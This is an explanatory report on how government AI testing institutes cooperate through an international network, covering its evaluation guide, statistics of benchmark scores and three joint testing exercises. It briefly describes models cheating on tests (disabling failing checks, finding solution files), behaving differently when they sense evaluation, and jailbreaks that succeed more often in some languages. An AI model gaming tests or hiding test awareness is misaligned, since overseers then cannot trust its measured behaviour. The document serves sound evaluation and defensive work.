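# Spreading the AI testing methods of government safety institutes beyond the International Network

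## The Network and what universal adoption would mean

An AI safety institute is a government body, or one with a government mandate, that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have spent two years comparing how they test models, and in July 2026 they completed their first document of agreed best practice.

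Most states are not members of the Network. Its methods might still reach them through ISO/IEC, the main international bodies for technical standards, or through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) or another part of the United Nations. How likely that is depends a good deal on what "universal adoption" means, since the term could describe at least four different outcomes.

### What an institute does

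*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides an institute's work into basic technical research, testing models with the companies that build them, and writing guidance for government and industry. A single public body rarely does all three. CSIS says institutes do because the field is young and moves fast, so governments need their own staff for each part.

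The Network's members go by different names. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the standards agency NIST. The EU takes part through its AI Office, which also has regulatory duties under the AI Act. Some members joined before they had a body called a safety institute, and CSIS read the inclusion of France, Kenya and Australia as a sign that more institutes were on the way. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) therefore described its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices".

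An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give an AI model or system to measure what it can do or how it behaves. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) define safety evaluation slightly more broadly, as the assessment of a system's capabilities, vulnerabilities and potential impacts.

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model would help somebody carry out a cyberattack. Its staff might build an imitation company network with weaknesses they have planted, give the model a command line and common hacking tools, and set it a goal such as reading a file on a protected server. They would run the attempt many times and record how far the model gets. Then they would improve the prompts and tools and run it again, because a clumsy set-up can make a capable model look weak. (Evaluators call this last part capability elicitation.)

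It is easy to read too much into an evaluation score. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the literature and concluded that nobody yet knows how to build evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. Changing the prompts alone can shift a score significantly. They also cite UK AISI's statement that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

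Their review includes an argument, attributed to a researcher named Righetti, that the two possible results do not carry equal weight. A model that cannot do the dangerous task is probably safe with respect to that risk, but one that can do it may still be harmless in practice. In the invented test above, breaking into the imitation network would not show that a model could break into a defended bank. A model's failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out what it can do.

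### Why governments test models themselves

Developers already test their own models, so the case for a public tester rests partly on its independence and on what governments know that companies don't. CSIS notes that the institutes are free of the financial interest that has led some people to doubt whether private safety work is adequate. At the Network's launch, the United States set up a taskforce on national security testing. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch...* (2024) lists the agencies behind it as the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security as well as cyberattacks. A private company would presumably struggle to judge alone whether a model's answer about a nuclear device reveals secret information.

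CSIS's favoured precedent is the US road safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. Most manufacturers selling in America take part willingly, because a good rating sells cars. The comparison is useful up to a point. Manufacturers, regulators and buyers broadly agree on what a crash test measures. A star rating is also meant to tell buyers how safe a car is, which UK AISI says its own evaluations do not do for AI systems.

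Access is also a weakness. In 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US institute, told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with the institute on tests, but other governments could not assume they would get the same commitment.

### From Seoul to San Diego

The Network grew out of a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks. In early 2024, Japan, Singapore and the EU set up institutes or offices, as Britain and the United States had already done. The first agreements between institutes were bilateral, such as the US–UK memorandum of April 2024. On 21 May 2024, at the next summit, a group of governments issued the Seoul Statement of Intent, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a network to carry it out. The statement listed things that cooperation "may include", such as shared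 research and jointly developed evaluations, but as CSIS noted, it set no specific goals or mechanisms.

Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement and looked like probable members. In September 2024, however, the US government announced a list with Kenya on it and without those two. The ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in San Francisco in November 2024 with the United States in the chair. NIST's account of the launch gives four areas of work:

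- research on AI safety
- best practices for testing
- common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results
- inclusion and information sharing around the world

The members also wrote that they wanted the benefits of AI to reach "countries at all stages of development", and scientists from governments outside the Network attended the meeting.

The US institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, part of what FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a continuing shift in approach under President Trump. The Network also dropped the word in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the Network's present name and Britain's new role as Network Coordinator, and attributed both to a "re-focus" on long-term priorities.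 The trade news service MLex (2025) highlighted the removal in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*.

The new name describes a narrower job. When the Network launched in 2024, its members had also taken on fake and synthetic content and a shared approach to risk assessment, while the work published in 2026 is mostly about how to measure. The narrower focus may help the methods spread. A testing procedure is easier to hand to a standards body than a view about how much risk is tolerable, and governments can agree on the procedure even if they disagree about the risk.

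NIST, however, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part in the Network to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Beijing seems unlikely to welcome a method promoted on those terms, whatever its technical merits.

The Network's membership has not changed. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), written after a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, lists the same ten members as at the launch, and nobody appears to have announced a new member or coordinator since.

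### Who is outside

The count of ten members somewhat understates the Network's reach, because the EU's seat represents 27 countries. France also has its own seat, while Germany and Italy are represented indirectly through the EU. Counted this way, the Network covers 35 of the UN's 193 member states. The other 158 are non-members, though a country can have an institute without being a member.

China is the most important case. It attended the Bletchley summit, but Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called the country "notable by its absence" from the founding list. China does have an institute with a similar name and subject, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which calls itself Beijing-AISI and helped to lead and write the report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. It is less clear how much the institute tests the most advanced models.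 India is not a member either, although NIST expected the Network's discussions to continue at the India AI Impact Summit.

Meanwhile, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Ethiopia is one of the 29, and Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) gives the organisation's aim as international cooperation and governance that keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. That aim is a general principle, and joining does not by itself give a country people who can test models.

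The number of institutes seems to overstate how many countries can test advanced AI. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation and worse on technical safety and evaluation. High-income countries were better prepared overall. They warn against treating the results as a ranking or extending them to countries outside the sample. The assessment would also miss any testing that a government keeps secret.

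### Four things "universal" could mean

A testing method could become universal in four ways: all states endorse the principle behind it, a standards body adopts it, all states run the tests, or all states accept one another's results. People who discuss global norms for AI testing tend to conflate these, but the invented cyberattack test shows how much they differ.

**Endorsing principles.** Every state could sign a declaration that independent testers should check whether advanced models can help with cyberattacks. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Paris on 9 November 2026, when President Macron gathered about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers, in person and online. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reports that he said everyone had committed to better "independent, public assessment" of the most advanced models,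 sharing alerts after serious incidents, and more accountability for developers. The Élysée published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which opens with the same sentence.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that evaluations under the call should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results should go into a public directory. It notes that the French announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. The French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

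A more basic gap is that a government can support all of this without having any view on testing methods, such as how many attempts the model should get at the imitation network or which tools it should have. Japan's prime minister, who took part, stressed that states could follow different approaches to monitoring models.

**Adopting a standard.** ISO/IEC could publish the cyberattack test as an international standard through its usual process of consensus and voting. The standard would specify how evaluators choose tasks, how many times they run them and what they record. It would not have to define what score is too dangerous. CSIS compares shared definitions to a common measuring stick, on which each country picks the level that suits its own risk tolerance.

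A standard of this kind could exist without any government endorsing anything, in Paris or elsewhere, and it could go unused for years if no law or contract called for it. Ten members of the Network agreed among themselves on its best practice document of July 2026, and UK AISI describes the document as support for third-party evaluators, so it is not a standard of this kind.

**Running the tests.** Every state could build its own imitation network and test the model on it. A defence ministry might do so with its own tasks and keep the results secret. Such testing would involve no shared principle, standard or exchange of results. If all 193 states did this, nobody could compare their scores. The Network's first joint exercise found that even small differences in method can affect results. This is also the most expensive kind of universal adoption, since each state needs staff, computing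 power and access to the model.

**Accepting results.** A state with no institute could use the British institute's score for a new model to decide whether its own ministries may buy the product. It would be relying on the tester's reputation, without having run any tests or signed any agreement, and the British method might not be a standard.

In its argument about trade, CSIS says that a developer may face prohibitive costs if it has to prove a model safe on ten different metrics for ten jurisdictions. Acceptance of one result by many states would remove much of that cost. But a common method does not guarantee acceptance. The United States and China could follow the same published procedure exactly, and each could still refuse the other's figures because it suspected that the laboratory had a reason to want a particular answer.

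For a country without an institute, accepting another institute's test results looks like the easiest way to get real information about a model. It is easy partly because it leaves the hardest question unanswered. A health ministry that accepts the British score learns how far the model got in a British simulated network, with British prompts and tools. The ministry would still have to decide whether that is tolerable for its own hospitals, with their own defences and old software.

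## What the shared testing methods consist of

In July 2026, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first agreed guidance, the twenty-page *Best Practice*. It explains how to run one kind of test, the automated evaluation of language models. Software scores each answer, often with the help of a second language model, and no human judges the answers one by one. The guide is for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. The members chose automated evaluations because new evaluators will probably run these first.

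The members' guide covers exam-like tests, with a fixed set of questions (evaluators call them items) and a mark for each answer. It assumes that someone else has already written the test. The guide would not cover the invented cyberattack test from the previous section, because a model that types commands, reads the output and decides what to try next is working as an agent, and the members left agentic evaluations for later.

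At almost every step, the members refer readers to an American document, NIST AI 800-2, for more detail. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it as an "initial public draft" on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version since, and the Network's bibliography cites the draft. Ten governments have therefore based their guidance on a text that NIST may still change.

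### From a purpose to a benchmark

Evaluators should begin by writing down why they are testing, since the reason affects every later choice. They might want to compare several models, or to judge whether one of them could help with cyberattacks. They then define what they want to measure, which the guide calls the measurement construct. One of the guide's examples is a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The definition should state what it leaves out, and evaluators should measure different abilities separately. If a chemistry test consists of long word problems, a low score could be due to weak chemistry knowledge or poor arithmetic.

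Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk it claims to measure. A score alone doesn't show this, so evaluators have to argue for it. The Network asks them to explain why the tasks fit the definition, compare the test with others on the same subject and discuss its weaknesses. It also asks them to consider external validity, which is whether the result would hold outside the test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity.

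A recent benchmark shows how hard construct validity is to achieve in practice. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US institute, now renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The questions cover knowledge that could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%.

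Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a language model. But a score on the 600 questions only measures how well models answer questions about chemistry. Estimating a novice's gain also requires knowing whether the novice could ask the right questions, recognise a wrong answer and do the laboratory work. The guide allows indirect measures like this if evaluators use threat models and subject experts to build evidence linking the measure to the outcome being studied.

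Most evaluators will choose from existing public benchmarks. The guide tells them to read some of the items where they can, and to check that the difficulty suits the models. If all the leading models score near the top, the benchmark is "saturated" and can no longer distinguish between them. A human baseline also helps, since a score of 10% could be poor or impressive depending on how well people score.

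Contamination is also a problem, because a model trained on the test questions, or on very similar ones, may score higher than it would on unseen questions. Scale withheld DualChem's data for this reason. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (July 2026) describes a comparable approach, in which model providers submit their models and NIST tests them on datasets that it keeps out of training.

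Automation can also distort the choice of test, because evaluators may drift towards abilities that a machine can score easily and away from the ones they care about. For example, it is fairly easy to score whether a model answers questions about a toxin correctly, but much harder to score whether its advice would get a confused beginner past a practical obstacle. The members want evaluators to treat automation as a deliberate choice and to compare the automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

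### Identical scoring and different prompts

The next part is the protocol, which fixes the items, the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring. The Network distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how evaluators score them. Prompts may differ between models, but scoring should always use the same criteria, graders and rubrics (written marking schemes that explain what an answer needs for each score).

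Suppose one grader accepts an answer that uses the right method but has a small mistake in the last line, while another rejects it. If the lenient grader marks model A and the strict one marks model B, the difference in the models' scores will come partly from the grading, and nobody could tell how much from the scores alone.

Models respond differently to the same prompt. One model might do best with a bare question, while another needs an instruction to work through the problem in steps. If both get the bare question, the second model's low score is a poor measure of what it could do for someone who knew how to prompt it. In tests of dangerous capabilities, the main concern is usually a determined user with that skill.

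In other cases, the prompt should stay fixed. A ministry may want to know which model works best in software that already has a prompt built into it. Tuning the prompt separately for each model would not show this.

The guide's weakness here seems to be that it sets no equal budget of attempts or staff time for each model. Evaluators who spend three weeks improving prompts for one model and an afternoon on another will probably favour the first, even if they score both the same way. They have to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, so a careful reader could notice the imbalance. But two institutes could both follow the guide and still publish quite different scores for the same model.

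### A worked example with 200 questions

Capability elicitation, the work of improving prompts, settings and tools between runs, is largely trial and error. This creates a statistical trap, because evaluators who try many prompts on the questions they later report will tend to pick a prompt that happens to suit those questions. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three sets with no overlap:

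- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items, which evaluators use to see by hand how the model behaves
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, on which they compare prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which they leave alone until the tuning is over and then use for the reported score

A benchmark of 200 items could have 4 exploratory items, 146 for tuning and 50 for evaluation. These proportions are only a rule of thumb. The absolute number of exploratory or tuning items is usually what matters, so evaluators with a very large benchmark don't need to use 70% of it for tuning.

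Suppose the model answers 30 of the 50 evaluation items correctly, a score of 60%. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. The calculation gives 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.136, or about 14 percentage points. The result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 46% to 74%, where "true accuracy" means the share the model would get right over an endless supply of similar questions.

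Suppose a second model gets 35 of the same 50 items right, or 70%. Both scores are uncertain, and treating them as independent gives a margin of error for the ten-point difference of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 19 points. The second model could therefore be well ahead of the first or somewhat behind it.

Evaluators can reduce the margin of error a bit by comparing the models question by question, since both answered the same questions. If the second model got 10 questions right that the first missed, and the first got 5 right that the second missed, the margin falls to about 15 points, which is still more than the ten-point lead.

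Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. If the evaluators had skipped tuning and used all 200 items for the final score, their margin would have been about 7 points, but the score might have reflected how the model performs with a bad prompt. A score of 67% on DualChem's 600 questions has a margin of about 4 points if each question counts once.

The same arithmetic shows why the evaluation items must stay out of tuning. If evaluators tried twenty prompts, each with a true accuracy of 60%, on the same 50 items and reported the best result, luck alone would raise the score to about 73% on average. This assumes the twenty results are independent. Real results would be correlated, so the inflation would be smaller, but not zero.

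The margin also depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. NIST AI 800-3, a separate document on statistics which NIST published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST says the two need different calculations. The 14-point margin in the example applies to similar questions in general. The uncertainty about accuracy on those 50 questions alone would be much smaller, and would come mostly from the model giving different answers on different runs.

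NIST favours a method that can estimate the difficulty of the questions alongside the ability of the models. It applied the method to 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks and concluded that, in many cases, the method measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. The Network's guide requires only some suitable measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, and recommends calculating beforehand how many items the test needs.

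### Settings, repeated attempts and LLM judges

Several settings can change a score without any change to the model. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and even at zero the answers can vary because of how the provider's computers process requests. Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering. More reasoning generally improves results and costs more. Evaluators should report these settings, as well as whether the model's safeguards were on and whether anyone tried to get around them.

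The guide recommends several attempts at each item, which reduces the effect of chance but can't replace a larger number of items. How evaluators combine the attempts changes what they measure. Under a rule called pass@k, a model gets credit if any of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in five would solve it at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. So evaluators could accurately score the same model at 89%, which may be the relevant figure for an attacker who can keep trying, or at 20%, which may be the relevant one for a clerk who will use the first answer.

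In comments on the NIST draft, Princeton University urged the agency to treat reliability as an objective separate from accuracy. Two models that both average 60% could differ greatly in how far users can rely on them. One might get the same questions right every time, while the other might get each question right on six attempts out of ten.

If an item has a definite answer, an ordinary program can check it. Open-ended answers usually need a human or an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) warns that such a judge can score inconsistently between runs and may share the biases of the system it scores. The main safeguard in the Network's guide is to have people score a representative sample and compare their scores with the judge's. Evaluators may also use several judges or rubrics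 and measure how often they agree.

Testers can use a human-marked sample to correct a judge's results as well as to expose a bad judge. Suppose an LLM judge passes 70% of 1,000 answers. People then re-mark 100 of these, chosen at random, and find 10 that the judge should have failed and 2 that it should have passed. The judge's pass rate was 8 points too high on the sample, so a better estimate for the full set is 62%. The guide mentions prediction-powered inference, which builds on this idea and also calculates the uncertainty of the corrected estimate. This method works only if the human markers are reliable, which may take some effort to arrange in a field such as chemistry.

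### Running the test and finding out what went wrong

The guide's instructions for writing code follow ordinary good software practice. Evaluators should number the versions of a test, build it from interchangeable parts and document its known limitations. The guide recommends using existing software, such as Inspect from UK AISI and Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, both of which include many public benchmarks. Evaluators should begin with small runs, so that a mistake affects ten questions rather than ten thousand.

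Evaluators should also keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and of the judge's decisions, and record the model version, the provider and the exact version of the code. Reading the logs helps them tell whether a low average score reflects a lack of ability. The model may instead have refused a third of the questions, or put correct answers in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise. When there are too many logs to read, evaluators can search for typical refusal phrases or use a language model to scan them, again after checking the scanner against human labels.

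Some models cheat by finding a way to score well without doing the task. They may search for the benchmark's answers online, disable a check that their code is failing or find a solution file left in the testing environment. Evaluators can cut off internet access where the test doesn't need it, isolate the environment and scan the logs for signs of cheating.

Test awareness is harder to deal with. A model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation, so its score may not predict what it does in ordinary use. Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested, and evaluators should report this along with the likely effect on the result. But a model may also recognise a test without saying so. The members acknowledge that measuring this unstated awareness is still a research problem, so they have agreed on what to report but have no remedy.

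Evaluators may also be testing a damaged copy of the model without knowing it. Providers sometimes store a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), and a faulty configuration can make the software pass prompts to the model incorrectly. The risk is greatest when evaluators run the model on their own computers, though it exists with commercial providers too. The guide recommends using the exploratory items to check that results roughly match published scores, including the developer's own, and investigating large differences.

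With four exploratory items, this check would catch only a badly broken copy. A copy whose accuracy had fallen from 80% to 60% would still get at least three of the four questions right almost half the time. Evaluators would do better to repeat the comparison on the tuning set. The check also makes an independent tester rely somewhat on the developer's figures, which might come from unusually favourable settings.

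### The eight points of agreement and five open questions

The July guide grew out of a shorter statement that the Network published in February 2026, following its meeting in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they develop or run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
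- Depending on the objective, they should test either the model's best performance or its performance in expected use.
- They should check the quality of the design and the results, even when resources are limited.
- A report should describe each evaluation separately, including any capability elicitation.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should be robust and apply beyond the test, with a statement of uncertainty.
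- Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently across them.

NIST called this a "preliminary consensus" and said it reflected many of the US institute's efforts, including the AI 800-2 draft. That draft therefore influenced both the February statement and the July guide.

Most of the eight points are easy to accept because they are general. The July guide adds detail on objectives, elicitation and quality checks, but has no instructions on languages and cultures, which the Network's joint exercises had already explored. It also has little on reporting. NIST's draft has three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The Network's guide has sections corresponding only to the first two. The missing part is probably the most useful one for a government that only reads reports and never runs tests.

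The February statement also listed five open questions. In July, UK AISI announced papers by individual members on three of them:

| Open question in February 2026 | Paper in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should evaluators use risk models, which set out how a measured ability could lead to harm? | None |
| What should evaluators prioritise when money, people and time are limited? | France |
| What information should they share, and what should they withhold? | Canada |
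| How flexible should report templates be? | None |
| How should they test whole AI systems? | Singapore |

France's institute advises starting from the decision that the test will inform, and Canada's argues for openness, with exceptions for dangerous material. Each paper comes from a single institute, so it has less standing than the guide that all ten members agreed on. The guide still lists how to set priorities with limited resources as an open question. It also makes the use of a risk model optional, but without one it is hard to know whether a high score is cause for concern.

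### Testing a whole system

A model is only one part of the product people use. A customer-service chatbot may combine a model with company documents, filters, a memory of earlier conversations and a tool for issuing refunds. Singapore AISI uses this kind of product to explain why a model's score can mislead. A model on its own might make up a historical fact. A chatbot might make up a refund policy, and a more autonomous system might pay the wrong refund or report a refund it never paid.

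Evaluators using Singapore's method first identify how a particular system could fail and how much harm each failure would do. They then copy the system's real operating conditions as closely as they can, including its tools and filters, but isolate the test so that it doesn't affect live services. The test data should resemble real use. A system that writes medical notes, for example, should be tested on summarizing conversations between clinicians and patients rather than on multiple-choice medical questions.

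Evaluators should check both an agent's final result and the steps it took to get there. The right measure depends on how much freedom the agent has. If a company requires its refund tool to follow a fixed series of steps, evaluators should check the exact sequence, but if an agent may choose its own steps, it makes more sense to check whether the final record is correct.

The paper offers no universal pass mark. It suggests identifying failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, then fixing and retesting the system until they stop. For everything else, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, similar products or people doing the same job.

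Experience in Singapore supports the emphasis on context. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports on a pilot in which testers examined AI applications that were in use. The testers most often used data specific to the application, and rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to check content safety in public-facing applications. The Network's guide is mainly about choosing and running off-the-shelf benchmarks, so it may be of limited help to a hospital or ministry that wants to know whether its own system is safe to use.

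Tests built around one system are also hard to compare with tests of another, as Singapore's paper acknowledges. A global norm for system testing could probably specify how evaluators should design and report a test, but it is much less clear that it could specify a test for everyone to run.

### How much of frontier risk testing the guide covers

The guide excludes several kinds of evaluation that bear directly on the dangers of advanced models:

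- **Agentic evaluations** measure what a system can do when it uses tools over many steps, as in the imitation company network.
- **Red-team tests** look for ways to get past a system's safeguards.
- **Propensity evaluations** measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user.
- **Human uplift studies** measure how much a model improves people's performance compared with their usual resources, such as an internet search.
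- **Expert capability assessments** use specialists to judge whether a model can do professional work.

It also excludes building new tests, interpreting results and the young field of "open-world" evaluations. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, repeats these limits in its summary for Australian readers.

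This greatly limits the guide's use in risk testing. For cyberattacks, an institute could follow the guide to measure how much a model knows about software weaknesses, but not to test whether it can break into a network. For chemical weapons, the institute could test a model on questions like DualChem's, but it would need an uplift study to find out whether the answers would help a real person. The guide is least useful for loss of control over AI systems, where the main concerns are what a model tends to do and what it can achieve as an agent.

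The ten governments have agreed on roughly the first stage of frontier risk testing, plus some habits that would improve the later stages. The first stage is still useful, especially for judging low scores, because the guide's most specific advice is about elicitation. Many of the guide's practices, such as keeping logs and separating tuning from evaluation, also apply to agentic tests. But a high score on a knowledge test means only that an institute needs to look further, and the members don't yet have a common method for doing that. High scores will presumably become more common as models improve.

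UK AISI wrote in July that the Network's members would next agree on further practices, with particular attention to agentic capabilities. No such guidance appears to have come out by late November 2026.

The United States has begun to fill some of the gaps alone. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments until 6 October on a draft about building evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method for assessments tailored to an organisation's objectives. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on a draft about uplift. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order now requires American agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, according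 to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. If the Network builds on these drafts as it built on AI 800-2, the other nine members will have to decide whether to adopt the term too.

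## What the three joint testing exercises showed

Members of the Network tested models together three times between late 2024 and mid-2025, mainly to try out methods. In the second and third exercises, they did not disclose which model got which score. The exercises are still the best public evidence on whether a method gives the same result when another institute runs it or when it is translated.

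| | November 2024 | Early 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths, reading and multilingual questions | Harmful requests | Fraud and data leaks by agents; hacking |
| Models tested | 1 | 2 | 2 for fraud and leaks, 2 for hacking |
| Languages | 14 on one benchmark | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Size | 3 public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
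| Scoring | Software | One LLM judge, then people | Two LLM judges and people; success rates for hacking |

### November 2024: three institutes and one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. They picked benchmarks that were probably saturated because they wanted to compare their procedures rather than learn something new about the model. The results are in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

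One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples before each question and asked it to reason in steps. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The model scored 96.4% in the US institute's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 89.9% in Singapore's.

The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text (parsing) and to the limit on how much the model could write. For example, a program that looks for a bare number might miss the correct answer in "so 18 apples remain", and a model that reaches the limit halfway through its reasoning leaves no answer to mark. After the teams fixed both problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

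The UK was still 1.6 points behind the US. The two institutes reported ranges of ±0.6 and ±0.5, which match one standard error on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, so the gap is about twice its standard error. Either chance or the prompts could explain it, since only the other two teams shared their examples.

On the second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, the teams used different prompts on purpose. The model reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which have no answer. The score, called F1, combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

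F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Institute | Prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed instructions tuned to the benchmark, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

This gap of more than nine points arose because the American team had tried harder to get a good score. Nobody had made a mistake, so debugging would not close it. One remedy the members tried was to report the spread of scores across prompting strategies instead of a single number.

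The Network also used two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect, to explore how such tools could work together. A platform sends the prompts, collects the answers and scores them, so its default settings, its copy of the benchmark and its parsing can all affect the result. The Network didn't publish scores from running the same prompts with the same settings on both platforms, so the pilot doesn't show how much the choice of platform alone matters. The teams didn't attribute Singapore's parsing problem to either platform.

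Only the US institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples of reasoning were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Early 2025: harmful requests in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), lists nine participants. The United States, which had helped to lead the pilot, isn't among them.

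The full set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, and 148 were about private information. Intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each. Some languages got only part of the set. Cantonese, for example, had 148 prompts and no jailbreaks.

Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) on Moonshot, and a third model rated whether each answer was acceptable, meaning relevant and safe. People who knew the language then rated the answers too, and the published scores use their ratings wherever the two disagreed. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. English usually scored slightly higher than the other languages, which were all within about 10–15% of it.

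The models also had a serious weakness to jailbreaks that these averages don't show. Japan's institute found that jailbreaks in Japanese worked on one model 63.7% of the time, compared with 26.3% in English. In Korea's comparison, 98 attacks succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English. The type of attack also mattered. In French, both models resisted more than 90% of attacks that used disguised words but only 20% of attacks that manipulated the format of the answer.

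On privacy, each model scored lower in English than in its best non-English language, one by about 8 points and the other by about 14.

The LLM judge disagreed with the human markers in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 19% |
| Telugu | 15% |
| Mandarin | 11% |
| Farsi | 9% |
| French | 8% |
| Korean | 7% |

A low rate of disagreement can be misleading if most answers are acceptable. Japan published a breakdown of 800 answers, 400 from each model. The judge agreed with people about 93% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. But the test was meant to catch unacceptable answers, and the judge passed 59 of the 111 that people found unacceptable, more than half.

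The judge's true performance may have been worse, because the annotators could see its verdict while they worked, which could have made them more likely to agree with it. Japan recommended hiding the verdict in future.

Members also ran a cybersecurity evaluation in parallel with the language tests. They don't appear to have published any results from it.

### One Telugu prompt from translation to review

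Canada's institute described how two models responded to a prompt in Telugu, a South Indian language that neither model officially supported. The prompt asked for tactics to launch a deepfake advertising campaign with a brand's spokesperson without permission. Both models refused the prompt in English.

Translation can introduce errors before a test is run. The Canadian team translated the prompts into Telugu by machine, and a native speaker corrected them. Many technical terms have no clear Telugu equivalent, and Telugu speakers often use the English word instead. A poor word choice can change what an item tests. In the Malay set, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to copy it, which sounds much more innocent.

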